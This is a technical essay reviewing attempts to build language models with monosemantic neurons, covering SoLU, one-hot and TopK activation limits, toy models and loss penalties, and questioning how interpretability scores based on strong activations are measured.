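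Bricken and colleagues were not very worried about this, because a feature's effect on the output of a one-layer model is roughly proportional to its activation, and most of this feature's total activation came from Arabic text. The same reasoning doesn't apply to SoLU neurons, because the extra LayerNorm sits between a neuron's visible activation and its effect. An activation that looks negligible can therefore have a large effect if the rest of the vector is also small.

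To establish that the left/right neuron carries hidden features, the team would have needed to show that its unrelated examples form recognisable groups and that its activations on them change the model's predictions. They showed neither, and the hackathon tests by Bagiński and colleagues did not settle the question.

### Why strong activations are a poor guide

Elhage and colleagues later questioned the measure behind the 660 ratings in a note added to their paper. A neuron's strongest examples show only whether it is monosemantic when it fires strongly. They had hoped that neurons that were monosemantic in these examples would tend to be monosemantic in general. Further experiments, which the note does not describe, made them less optimistic, at least once researchers optimise for clean strong activations. They concluded that the measure is probably not a good guide for experiments with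 architectures meant to be monosemantic.

In an ordinary network, nothing in the design treats strong and weak activations very differently, so it's reasonable to hope that one is evidence about the other. SoLU with the extra LayerNorm does treat them differently, so a neuron can have clean strong activations even if it responds to as many things as before. If researchers also use this score to choose between architectures, they will tend to select designs that move the mixing into weak activations as well as designs that reduce it.

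Weak activations can matter a good deal even in networks not designed to be monosemantic. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) removed each neuron of the image classifier ResNet-50, one at a time, and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on 50,000 images. The 100 images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect on average. The top tenth of images accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%. Each of the 100 images matters about seven or eight times as much as a typical one, but there are too few of them to account for much of the total.

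The content can also change with the strength of activation. One of the neurons that Oikarinen and Weng describe responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Someone who looked only at its strongest images would reasonably call it a snow neuron. (These are results for an image model without SoLU, and the measure counts any change in either direction, including small harmful ones. The percentages might be quite different in a SoLU language model.)

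Some secondary behaviours are easy to miss even among fairly strong activations. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* describes a neuron in the smallest GPT-2 model with two distinct behaviours. Among examples that reached at least 75% of the neuron's maximum activation, one behaviour was almost 50 times as common as the other. A rater who saw 20 of these examples, drawn at random, would have about a two-thirds chance of never seeing the rarer behaviour. Even if up to four of the 20 showed it, the neuron would still pass under the 80% rule.

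A rule can also be too broad and still pass. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that fires on pictures of cats and dogs but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. If only the pictures on which the neuron fires are scored, the description "animal" gets the same perfect score as the correct description, "pet". Telling them apart requires checking pictures of animals on which the neuron does not fire. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures of how well a description fits a neuron, and scoring only the strongest examples was among those that failed their basic checks. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) repeats the criticism and instead uses the correlation between the description and the neuron's activations across all inputs.

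The SoLU raters had the same problem, because they saw non-firing examples only if these happened to be in the same snippet as a firing one. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that a neuron might fire on only some cases of the pattern a rater had in mind. The raters also used the same snippets to come up with each rule and to judge it. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using separate data for these two steps, because otherwise a rule can fit the examples by chance.

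Rules that are too broad, or that fit by accident, could inflate the scores of both ordinary and SoLU neurons. This is a reason to doubt that 60% of SoLU neurons are monosemantic, but it doesn't obviously explain why they scored higher than ordinary neurons. Ignoring weak activations could explain the difference, because SoLU changes how strong and weak activations compare.

Even if raters saw every activation, their ratings might not establish that a neuron is monosemantic. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that a unit is monosemantic only if it corresponds to a single causally relevant variable in the model's computation and splitting it further would not improve the explanation. A rater reading snippets of text sees which inputs make a neuron fire but not how the model uses that activation.

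### Net gain or false sense of completeness

Elhage and colleagues considered SoLU an improvement overall, mainly because it let them find features they could not find before. Despite considerable effort, they had made almost no progress on neurons in the early layers of ordinary models. In SoLU models, they easily understood many early-layer neurons, including three that respond to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively. In the middle layers, they found a neuron that fires on numbers only when the numbers count people.

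Some of these findings have better support than a quick rating. In a one-layer model, a neuron affects the output directly, so one can multiply its output weights by the unembedding matrix to see how it changes the probability of each token. The team did this for a neuron that fires on base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. As one would expect, the neuron made random-looking strings of mixed upper and lower case more likely and common English words less likely. This check doesn't depend on the rater's impression, and the neuron's base64 role would be real even if it also had a hidden second role.

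The case against SoLU is that the features it hides may be harder to study than they were in an ordinary model. Elhage and colleagues suspected that there are many such features and that the model would predict less well without them. A researcher who looked only at the visible activations might not notice that anything was missing.

These positions are compatible, and Elhage and colleagues held both. Which one matters more depends on the researcher's goal. A researcher who wants examples of what language models represent can use the readable neurons and accept that the list is incomplete. But those neurons provide little evidence that a model does *not* represent something, such as a plan to deceive its users, because that feature could be among the hidden ones. An ordinary model might even be safer for that purpose, since its neurons are visibly hard to interpret and so less likely to give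 a researcher false confidence.

*Anthropic's SoLU Softmax Linear Unit* asks whether the features that become readable are the most common or important ones, and says that this would increase confidence in the method. The ratings cannot show this, because every neuron counts equally however much it contributes to predictions. A score of 60% is a share of neurons, and the share of the layer's computation that someone understands could be much smaller.

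### How later papers summarise the result

Some later accounts report only the favourable findings. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) credits SoLU with helping networks learn interpretable neurons without a significant loss of performance, and its summary does not mention hidden features. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) presents an automatic method for describing neurons and tests it on a SoLU model. The method starts from the 20 strongest examples for each neuron, so its descriptions miss what the original ratings missed.

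OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* also found that changing the activation function made neurons easier to explain, as measured by the scores of descriptions that GPT-4 wrote. But OpenAI takes even a high score, 0.8 or above, to mean that the description accounts for most of what a neuron does when it fires most strongly. An improvement in these scores could have the same cause as the improvement from SoLU.

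Other accounts mention the hidden features but claim more than the evidence supports. For example, *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* says that SoLU pushed polysemanticity into other neurons and the LayerNorm. A LayerNorm has no room to store features, because its only learned parameters are a gain and an offset for each neuron. No one showed that the features went to *other* neurons, either. In the one case the team examined closely, the unrelated examples appeared in the left/right neuron itself.

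Barez and colleagues come closer when they describe secondary neurons that SoLU suppresses but that remain polysemantic, and a LayerNorm that can amplify them again. But this suggests that some neurons are clean and others are mixed, whereas the left/right neuron looked clean when it fired strongly and mixed when it fired weakly. They also write in their summary table that the LayerNorm "displaces superposition", and they use the result to motivate constraints on the whole network. The SoLU result is not evidence that features moved into the residual stream or the attention heads, because Elhage and colleagues compared neuron activations before and after one LayerNorm and did not test whether SoLU changed how features overlap anywhere else.

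Even within the MLP layer, displacement remains unproven. The left/right experiment compared two points in the same SoLU model, so it shows how the LayerNorm changes which examples activate a neuron, but not what the neuron would have looked like without SoLU. An ordinary model of the same size might have a left/right neuron with just as many unrelated weak activations. If so, SoLU would have made the mixture harder to see without adding to it.

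## Networks with one active neuron at a time

In SoLU models, features can persist in weak activations. A stricter constraint, called one-hot activation, lets only one neuron in a layer fire at a time, which leaves no weak activations. Bricken and colleagues report training models this way at Anthropic in their 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders, and they found that the neurons were still polysemantic.

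They had expected that one could probably build a model without superposition, but that it would predict text much worse. Such a model would still have been valuable for research, even if it was too inefficient for practical use. Instead, they found that removing superposition did not make the neurons cleanly interpretable, and concluded that the approach was "more fundamentally non-viable". They blame cross-entropy, the loss function used to train language models.

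### Why cross-entropy favours a mixed neuron

The example has a single neuron, which is either on or off, and four features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one feature is present at a time, each is equally likely, and each is always followed by its own token. The model's prediction depends only on whether the neuron is on. The cross-entropy loss is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

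Suppose the neuron fires only for A. When it is on, the model predicts A's token with certainty and the loss is zero. When it is off, the model can't distinguish B, C and D, so the best it can do is give each of their tokens a probability of 1/3, for a loss of $\ln 3$. The average is

$$\tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82.$$

If the neuron fires for both A and B, two candidates remain whether it is on or off. The model gives each a probability of 1/2, so the loss is always $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The model therefore predicts better with the mixed neuron than with the clean one, even though it never identifies any feature with certainty.

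More generally, suppose the layer's states sort $n$ equally likely features into groups of sizes $m_1, m_2, \dots$. The loss is then $\sum_i \frac{m_i}{n}\ln m_i$. Because $m \ln m$ grows faster than $m$, one large group adds more loss than several medium-sized ones, and the loss is lowest when the groups are equal in size.

The difference can be very large in a wider layer. With 1,000 features and 100 neurons, exactly one of which fires on each token, the loss is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ if every neuron covers ten features. If 99 neurons cover one feature each and the last covers the other 901, the loss is about 6.1, not much better than the 6.9 of a model with no information about the input.

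These mixed neurons don't meet Shi and colleagues' definition of superposition, which requires that feature directions overlap and that a decoder can still recover each feature. The network has merged A and B, at least in this layer, so no decoder can tell them apart just from the fact that the neuron is on. The best possible estimate explains only a third of the variance in whether A is present.

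This depends on the neuron being binary. A neuron that could fire at strengths 0, 1, 2 and 3 could respond to several features and still represent all four separately. For example, if the score for token $j$ is $K(js - j^2/2)$, where $s$ is the neuron's strength and $K$ is a large constant, the correct token always gets the highest score and the loss is close to zero. A limit of one active neuron per layer therefore rules out superposition only if it also limits what the neuron's strength can encode.

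### Squared error

Bricken and colleagues point out that other loss functions don't necessarily reward mixing. With squared error, a clean solution can have the same loss as a mixed one, or a lower loss. Their example shows both cases if we score the predicted probabilities by their squared distance from the correct answer (1 for the right token and 0 for the others). In the last two columns below, A is present a third of the time, and B, C and D are each present two ninths of the time.

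| Neuron fires for | Cross-entropy, equal frequencies | Squared error, equal frequencies | Cross-entropy, A more common | Squared error, A more common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.39 | 0.75 | 1.37 | 0.74 |
| A only | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

With equal frequencies, the two arrangements have exactly the same squared error, because a group of $m$ features contributes $(m-1)/n$ to the loss and the total therefore depends only on the number of groups. When A is slightly more common, giving it its own neuron results in lower squared error, while the mixture still results in lower cross-entropy. This is because squared error differs little between bad guesses. Choosing among 900 equally likely tokens gives a squared error of 0.999 and choosing among ten gives 0.9, so breaking up a large group reduces the loss only slightly. The corresponding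 cross-entropies are 6.8 and 2.3.

Bricken and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders avoid this problem because they learn by minimizing squared error. But *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders also mix features when those features frequently occur together.

### Toy models with monosemantic neurons

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) produced networks whose neurons were mostly monosemantic, without increasing the loss. Each input was built from 512 features, each present with probability 1/64, so eight were present on average. A fixed random matrix compressed these into 64 numbers, which the network passed through one layer of ReLU neurons, usually 1,024. In the main task, the network was trained to recover the strength of all 512 features, with squared error as the loss.

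Because the features were known, the team could measure monosemanticity directly. They presented each feature alone and divided a neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all features. They called a neuron monosemantic if this ratio exceeded 0.999.

Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had nearly monosemantic neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons fired for most of the features, and the team could not work out what algorithm those networks used.

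The monosemantic neurons had negative biases. A bias is a constant added to a neuron's input, so a ReLU neuron with a negative bias stays off until its input passes a threshold. This filters out weak interference from other features. To steer training towards such neurons, Jermyn and colleagues started all the biases at around −1. At first no neuron fired and the network couldn't learn, so they slowly shrank the biases towards zero until neurons began to respond, and stopped shrinking them for the second half of training. The networks then became mostly monosemantic at every learning rate. A penalty on the neurons' activations could produce similar monosemanticity, but with a slightly higher loss.

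The effect of negative initial biases also depended on the number of neurons. With 128 neurons or fewer, they made no visible difference to the loss. With 256 to 512, the more monosemantic networks had slightly higher loss, and with more than 512, when there were more neurons than features, they had lower loss. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively suggested that polysemanticity compensates for having too few neurons. They also tried to reduce the computation wide layers need by leaving out some of the connections between layers, but even modest cuts raised the loss considerably.

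Even the most monosemantic networks had some highly polysemantic neurons: 33 when the input had 32 dimensions, 65 when it had 64, and 130 when it had 128. These neurons raise each output slightly in proportion to the input, which reduces the error because the network cannot determine with certainty that a feature is absent. Networks trained without the method had far more polysemantic neurons, which suggests that the method did not push mixing into these ones. Because these networks have no attention heads or residual stream, the experiment can't show whether mixing would move into those parts of a transformer.

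The results are compatible with Anthropic's example. Jermyn and colleagues used squared error, and their cleanest networks had twice as many neurons as features, so they met neither of the conditions that make mixing beneficial in the example. Jermyn was a core contributor to the 2023 paper, which says that later tests on more realistic tasks suggested the equal losses were specific to the task. An early sign of this appeared in 2022, when the more monosemantic networks achieved a lower loss at computing absolute values. On that task, negative starting biases reliably produced the more monosemantic networks only when combined with a high learning rate or a slower shrinking of the biases.

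### Mixing by chance

A network can also end up with mixed neurons when it has enough neurons to represent each feature separately and gains nothing from mixing. *Incidental polysemanticity* demonstrates this in a small network that encodes $n$ features in $m \ge n$ neurons and reconstructs them through a ReLU. Each training example contains a single feature. The loss is squared error plus an L1 penalty on the total size of the activations.

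The penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount, while learning strengthens weights in proportion to their size. Large weights therefore grow and small ones disappear, until each feature is left with one neuron, usually the one that happened to have the largest weight for it at the start. Two features have the same starting favourite with probability $1/m$. If their weights on that neuron have the same sign, they interfere and at least one of them loses the neuron. But in half the cases the signs are opposite, so one feature makes the neuron positive and the other makes it negative. The output ReLU can then tell them apart, and nothing in training separates them. With about $n^2/2$ pairs of features, the expected number of polysemantic neurons is

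$$\frac{n^2}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac12 = \frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons matched this formula. It gives 64 polysemantic neurons when there are as many neurons as features, and still about four when there are sixteen times as many. Eliminating polysemantic neurons by widening the layer therefore requires the number of neurons to approach the square of the number of features. To do it with fewer neurons, the post suggests duplicating a polysemantic neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise and continuing training, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a paper on the same effect, reports that noise in the neurons, as well as regularisation, can cause it.

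The sparsity penalty is part of the cause. It concentrates each feature on a single neuron, as the designer of a monosemantic network would want, but it does so regardless of whether that neuron already represents another feature.

It is unclear how common this is in language models. A commenter on the post objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together. If two features with opposite signs were both present, they would cancel and the network would lose both, so training would favor separating them. One of the researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely co-occur in practice. The toy network's neurons can also be negative, unlike neurons that have passed through a ReLU, so this exact kind of sharing couldn't occur in an ordinary ReLU layer. But two features that never appear in the same context could still share a neuron if a later layer used the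 context to tell them apart.

### How far Anthropic's verdict reaches

Bricken and colleagues conclude that architectural changes cannot create "fully monosemantic language models". Their evidence is the four-feature example and a set of experiments that they describe in a few sentences, without model sizes or interpretability scores. According to the paper's contributions statement, Brian Chen, who ran the experiments, produced models whose neurons typically fired in isolation but were still polysemantic. It's reasonable to believe that the neurons mixed features, but harder to say how much they did or whether the mixing would persist in a wider layer.

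The example assumes too few neurons for the features. With four states instead of two, the model could identify every feature and the loss would be zero, so cross-entropy would favour clean neurons. The example also gives each feature a different next token, which makes every pairing equally good. If A and B predicted the same token, pairing them would give an average loss of 0.35, half that of pairing A with C. Cross-entropy should therefore favour merging features with similar predictions. To a researcher, some of the resulting neurons might seem to represent one broad feature, such as numbers in general, instead of a mixture.

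One-hot activation is also an extreme constraint. A token in a French legal document might require features for French, legal language and the current word, but only one neuron can fire. The layer therefore needs a separate neuron for each combination of features, or it has to ignore some of them. Allowing even a few active neurons greatly relaxes this constraint. A layer of 8,192 neurons has 8,192 possible choices of one active neuron and about $5 \times 10^{26}$ choices of eight. The language model of Korznikov and colleagues has a limit of eight, and its neurons were much easier to interpret than those of a control model with matched loss.

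There is some evidence that units can be fairly clean when only one is active. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, fine-tuned transformers so that each attention head and MLP block replaced its output with the closest vectors, or codes, from a learned list. In one experiment, each list had 10,000 codes and only one could be active at a time. The model predicted sequences generated by a machine with 100 states, each written as two digits. Codes matched to particular states identified those states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. Replacing the MLP codes for one state with those for another changed the model's predictions accordingly.

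This reduced the share of generated transitions that were valid from 97% in the original model to 64%. Tamkin and colleagues also trained with a squared-error term that keeps each code close to the activation it replaces, so they don't show that cross-entropy alone would produce clean codes. In their natural-language models, they allowed at least eight active codes per list.

With only the attention heads constrained, the model produced valid transitions in the state-machine task 96% of the time. The MLP blocks may have taken over work that the constrained heads could no longer do, which would be a step towards displacement. But the heads may have had little to do in this task, and the team did not test whether features in the MLP blocks overlapped more than before.

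Anthropic's result gives good reason to doubt that sparsity alone guarantees monosemantic neurons, but little reason to rule out large improvements. It also doesn't establish why neurons in the one-hot models mixed features. If the cause was cross-entropy, the mixing should mostly disappear once the layer has enough neurons, and features that share a neuron should tend to predict similar tokens. If the cause was chance at initialisation, the features that share a neuron should change with the random seed, and some mixing should remain even in quite wide layers. Training one-hot models of several widths, with several seeds each, would help distinguish these causes.

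Neither cause involves displacement. In the four-feature example, A and B share a neuron because the model does not distinguish them, and no other component represents the difference. In the incidental case, the features share a neuron although other neurons are free. A researcher therefore can't infer from mixed neurons in a sparse layer that the constraint pushed features elsewhere. In a transformer, the residual stream might still carry the distinction between A and B after a mixed neuron has fired, but it might also do so without the constraint.

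## Transformers in which only a few MLP neurons may fire

A looser version of the one-hot constraint allows a small, fixed number of neurons to fire at each token. Korznikov and colleagues trained their Sparse Transformer this way, applying a rule called TopK gating only to the MLPs. The model's neurons are more interpretable, but it needs wider layers.

### How TopK gating works

A TopK layer first computes the activation of every neuron, including the ReLU. It then keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets all the others to zero:

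$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)).$$

Each column of $V_{\text{out}}$ is the vector that one neuron writes to the residual stream, so the layer's output is a weighted sum of at most $K$ known vectors.

Suppose six neurons receive the inputs (4, 1, −2, 3, 0.5, 0) and $K$ is 2. ReLU gives (4, 1, 0, 3, 0.5, 0), and the gate keeps the two largest values, giving (4, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0). SoLU would instead shrink the second neuron's activation from 1 to about 0.03, which a later LayerNorm can enlarge again if the rest of the vector is small too. TopK sets that activation to zero, so no later rescaling can restore it. When $K$ is 8, a feature spread evenly over 100 neurons loses at least 92 of them this way. Korznikov and colleagues chose an exact cut-off because they argue that SoLU's soft suppression can mask polysemantic neurons without eliminating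 them.

However, the gate selects activations by rank, not size, so eight weak activations still get through at a token where every neuron responds weakly. TopK therefore closes the route that Elhage and colleagues suspected in SoLU but doesn't guarantee that a neuron fires only when its main feature is clearly present.

The hard cut-off also makes training more difficult. A neuron below the cut-off at a token contributes nothing there and so gets no training signal from it, and a neuron that is always below the cut-off stays dead. Every 1,000 steps, Korznikov and colleagues gave new random weights to any neuron that fired on fewer than about five tokens in a million. Even so, 22.9% of neurons were dead in their widest model with $K = 8$. In the model they chose for their main experiments, which is half as wide, 3.5% were dead.

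### The Sparse Transformer

That model has five layers, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, of which eight can fire at a time. Korznikov and colleagues trained it on TinyStories, a set of short children's stories written by GPT-4. It is one of 35 models, covering seven widths, each trained with four values of $K$ and once with no limit. All 35 share one random seed and see the data in the same order, so they are easy to compare, but the experiment doesn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

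The sparse model's interpretability score, averaged over 100 random neurons, is 0.866, compared with 0.605 for the loss-matched dense model and 0.667 for the width-matched one. The 95% confidence intervals of the sparse model (0.82 to 0.91) and the width-matched one (0.61 to 0.72) do not overlap, so chance in the choice of neurons can't explain the gap between them.

The researchers also inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each. One in the third layer fires on the word "lesson" when a character learns a moral at the end of a story. Another, in the last layer, fires on loud noises.

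### Paying for sparsity with width

Across the 35 models, the validation loss roughly followed a simple formula, in which $M$ is the number of MLP neurons per dimension of the residual stream:

$$\mathcal{L}(M,K) = 1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015}.$$

Making the layer eight times sparser, by lowering $K$ from 64 to 8, multiplies the predicted loss by $8^{0.015}$, an increase of about 3%. Increasing the layer's width $M$ by a factor of $8^{0.015/0.038} \approx 2.3$ would cancel this increase.

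The factor of 2.3 is uncertain. Given the confidence intervals of the two exponents, it could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 3. The formula also predicts a loss of 1.44 for the main model, whose actual loss is 1.466. This error is more than half the predicted effect of reducing $K$ from 64 to 8, and its direction suggests that sparsity raises the loss more than the formula predicts.

Moreover, the figure of 2.3 compares one sparse model with another. The loss-matched dense model has 1,024 neurons per layer, so matching its loss with $K = 8$ required eight times the width. The extra neurons also add computation, because the layer has to compute all 8,192 activations to find the eight largest. Sparsity reduces computation only in the second matrix multiplication.

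Korznikov and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts models could make such widths practical. These models divide the MLP into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few to run at each token. This already makes the MLP 8 to 64 times wider without a proportional increase in computation. There is some evidence that mixture-of-experts models are also easier to interpret. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that their neurons are significantly less polysemantic than those in dense models. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) combined routing with sparse activation inside each expert, and reported lower perplexity than GPT-2 and better interpretability than sparse autoencoders.

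Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested a narrower kind of feature, the presence of a particular pair of words. They found almost no neurons in dense models that fired most strongly on an example containing the intended pair, but in a mixture-of-experts version of Google's Gemma 4, they found such a neuron for 20.1% of the pairs.

### Squeezing the sparse layer into a dense one

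If features mix because there are too few neurons, copying a wide sparse layer into a narrow one should create mixed neurons. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by distillation, training one network to imitate another. They gave a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons the same inputs as the Sparse Transformer's middle MLP layer, which has eight times as many neurons, and trained it to reproduce that layer's outputs. The smaller MLP left 7.8% of the variation in those outputs unexplained.

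To find which student neurons represented each teacher neuron, the researchers measured the average activation of every student neuron on the tokens where the teacher neuron fired. For each teacher neuron, about 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of the total activation. Each student neuron, in turn, drew 80% of its activity from about 150 teacher neurons. These numbers are consistent, since 8,192 teacher neurons with 20 connections each, spread over 1,024 student neurons, gives 160 connections per student neuron.

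One student neuron combined four teacher neurons that respond to "own", "they", "together" and "upon" and promote quite different next words. Teacher neurons that often fired together tended to share student neurons. The teacher's weights also partly predicted the student's. The researchers averaged the weight vectors of the teacher neurons that a student neuron combined, weighting each by its contribution. This average had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the student neuron's own weights, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled pairing.

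The student minimised squared error, so the cross-entropy effect that Bricken and colleagues blamed for mixed neurons in their one-hot models can't explain this result. A shortage of neurons was enough to produce heavy mixing.

The experiment also suggests that when a designer imposes TopK on a dense layer and widens it, many of the layer's features could get neurons of their own and wouldn't need to move to another component. But the student imitates a layer that was already sparse. A dense model trained directly on the stories might compute different features, so we can't infer from the figure of 150 how many features a neuron in an ordinary transformer represents.

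### Weak activations and combinations of neurons

The interpretability score depends mostly on strong activations. GPT-4o-mini tested each neuron's description on 20 new examples, ten on which the neuron fired and ten on which it was silent. The ten active examples were sampled at random in proportion to activation strength. Suppose a neuron fires equally often at full strength and at a tenth of it, and its description fits all the strong activations but is unrelated to the weak ones. Weak activations would make up only one eleventh of the active examples on average, so the neuron would score about 0.95 even though the description is wrong for half of its activations.

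In ordinary networks, the choice of examples strongly affects how monosemantic neurons appear. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with the features of transcoders, which are wide sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP layer. On the strongest activations, the neurons seemed about as monosemantic as the transcoder features, but on examples from the whole range of activations, they did noticeably worse. Sampling by activation strength therefore probably inflates the dense controls' scores at least as much as the sparse model's. The gap between 0.866 and 0.605 looks fairly reliable, but the 0.866 itself may be too high.

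The 20 neurons that Korznikov and colleagues inspected by hand are more informative here, because the published examples include activations at about a tenth of each neuron's maximum. The "lesson" neuron still makes sense at that level, firing on "that" in phrases such as "learned that it's important to share". Another neuron fires most strongly on the colon or dash just before a story reveals something surprising. Its weak examples include a character noticing something special in the garden and a princess hearing that her brother is tired, and it's hard to see what the two have in common.

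The same problem was more obvious in a sparse autoencoder with a similar gate. *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows a unit that responded most strongly to images of polar bears and ice, but also weakly to images of sports and food.

A TopK layer can also represent features by combinations of neurons. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Interpretable by Construction*, which describes a different sparse architecture, warned that training such units on cross-entropy would move superposition into features that occur together. One unit firing alone could mean "dog", another firing alone "cat", and both together "bird". Two neurons would then represent three features despite the limit on active neurons.

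The post's author replied by proposing a check of whether units that often fire together do so more than their separate frequencies predict. This test is too strict because clean features can be correlated too. For example, a neuron for hunger and a neuron for food should often fire together in children's stories. A better test would check whether the pair fires in a context that neither neuron's description covers, and whether later layers respond differently to the pair than to each neuron alone. If this kind of coding were common in the Sparse Transformer, it should also lower the ordinary scores somewhat, since the "dog" neuron would fire strongly on birds.

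Setting $K$ too low might even cause units to mix features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained sparse autoencoders on artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were present on average. When they allowed only five active units, the autoencoder learned units that mixed correlated features. Its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an autoencoder built from the true features under the same limit. They also proved that whenever the limit is below the true number of active features, an autoencoder built from the true features does not have the lowest error.

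A transformer layer has a different objective and doesn't have to represent everything in the stream, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But it suggests that neurons might be cleanest at some intermediate $K$, and that the best value would be higher for richer text. Korznikov and colleagues report scores only for $K = 8$ and for dense models. Scoring their public models with $K$ of 16, 32 and 64 would test this with little compute.

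### The components without a limit

The Sparse Transformer puts no sparsity constraint on its token embeddings, attention heads or residual stream. The output vectors of a layer's 8,192 neurons also have to share the stream's 256 dimensions. Features that eight active neurons can't carry may be lost, merged or moved to another component. The interpretability scores can't distinguish these outcomes, because they cover only the neurons that fire.

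The circuit results are also inconclusive. Korznikov and colleagues looked for small sets of neurons that reproduce the model's prediction on 16 prompts, and the median circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.95 had 12 neurons. That is few, given that about 400 neuron activations can occur over a ten-token prompt, but the attention heads keep running throughout.

For the prompt "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons are enough to restore 96% of the probability of "mirror", yet removing those three leaves 90.5% of it. Removing a circuit of 20 neurons still leaves 62.5%. Korznikov and colleagues infer that redundant pathways support the same word. Those pathways could run through other MLP neurons or through attention heads that copy information from "brushed" and "hair". Removing all the MLP neurons would help distinguish these possibilities, but the smallest reported circuit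 has one neuron. If "mirror" stayed likely without any MLP neurons, the three-neuron circuit would explain very little.

It's also unclear how much of the circuits' compactness is due to TopK. The researchers extracted circuits only from the sparse model, and Shabalin and Piotrowski cite recent work that found comparably sparse and faithful circuits among ordinary MLP neurons in some settings.

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, applied the TopK gate to the residual stream output of every layer except the last two, which makes constrained and unconstrained layers easy to compare. The gate kept 64 of 1,024 or 2,048 coordinates. They used entropy to measure how evenly each coordinate's activation was spread over the vocabulary, with lower values for more selective coordinates. In the 24-layer models, entropy was about 6 to 7 in the constrained layers and rose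 sharply in the last two.

An ordinary model's last layers also had an entropy of about 8 to 9, so this rise may not be displacement, even though it looks like it. One would expect high entropy in any stream without a privileged basis, whether or not there is a constraint earlier in the network. The rise would be evidence of displacement only if the last two layers were more mixed than those of an ordinary model that predicts equally well.

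The constrained models also predicted considerably worse. With 1,024 coordinates and 24 layers, perplexity rose from 11.76 to 14.96, an increase in loss of about 0.24 nats. Takahashi and colleagues describe accuracy on other tasks as largely on par, but it fell from 56% to 31% on the easier half of a school science test, where guessing would give 25%. Some features may therefore have disappeared altogether.

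The best hint that the dense layers take over some of the work comes from a smaller, eight-layer experiment. Perplexity was 19.40 with every layer constrained, 17.06 with one dense layer at the end and 16.13 with two, compared with 14.67 for an ordinary model. Two dense layers therefore removed about two thirds of the extra loss, measured in nats. Perhaps they hold features that no longer fit in the constrained layers. A simpler explanation is that 64 active coordinates are too few to set the scores of 32,000 possible next tokens, so the last layer in particular needs to be dense.

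### Penalties in place of a hard limit

A designer can also add a term to the loss that discourages polysemantic neurons without limiting how many can fire. In 2026, the online essay *Training for Interpretability* compared several such penalties with TopK in six-layer models with about 30 million parameters, which were also trained on TinyStories. It measured polysemanticity as the entropy of a neuron's activations over categories of context, and also reported judgments made by hand of 20 neurons in most of the models.

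| Constraint | Change in perplexity (from 19.8) | Change in polysemanticity | Monosemantic by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 5 of 20 |
| orthogonality penalty | +1.5 | +15% | 4 of 20 |
| anti-polysemanticity penalty | +0.5 | −20% | 7 of 20 |
| L1 penalty | +3 | −5% | not reported |
| TopK, 10% of neurons active | +0.7 | −30% | 9 of 20 |

The orthogonality penalty discourages correlations between neurons' activations. It reduced these correlations by about 40%, but the neurons became more polysemantic. Uncorrelated neurons can still be polysemantic. For example, if two independent features $f_1$ and $f_2$ vary equally, neurons that compute $f_1 + f_2$ and $f_1 - f_2$ are uncorrelated, although each responds to both features.

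When features are correlated, the penalty may favor mixing them. Suppose features $f_1$ and $f_2$ each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is $\rho$. Two neurons that each compute one of these features also have a correlation of $\rho$, which increases the penalty. Replacing the second neuron with one that computes $f_2 - \rho f_1$ removes the correlation by mixing the first feature into the second neuron. Many features of language are correlated, so this could explain why polysemanticity went up instead of staying the same.

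The anti-polysemanticity penalty directly targets the entropy that the essay uses to measure polysemanticity, so an improvement on that measure is not surprising. The penalty worked only when it was weak. At 100 times the best strength, the model largely stopped predicting well and polysemanticity got worse.

The L1 penalty, which pushes all activations towards zero, looks like a poor choice in this table, but it harms larger models much less. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) recommends ReLU with an L1 term as a simple way to make MLPs sparse. *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026) added the term partway through training and found that the loss barely rose even when more than 90% of activations were zero, and that larger models were easier to make sparse. These results concern how much sparsity hurts performance, and sparse activations aren't necessarily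 interpretable.

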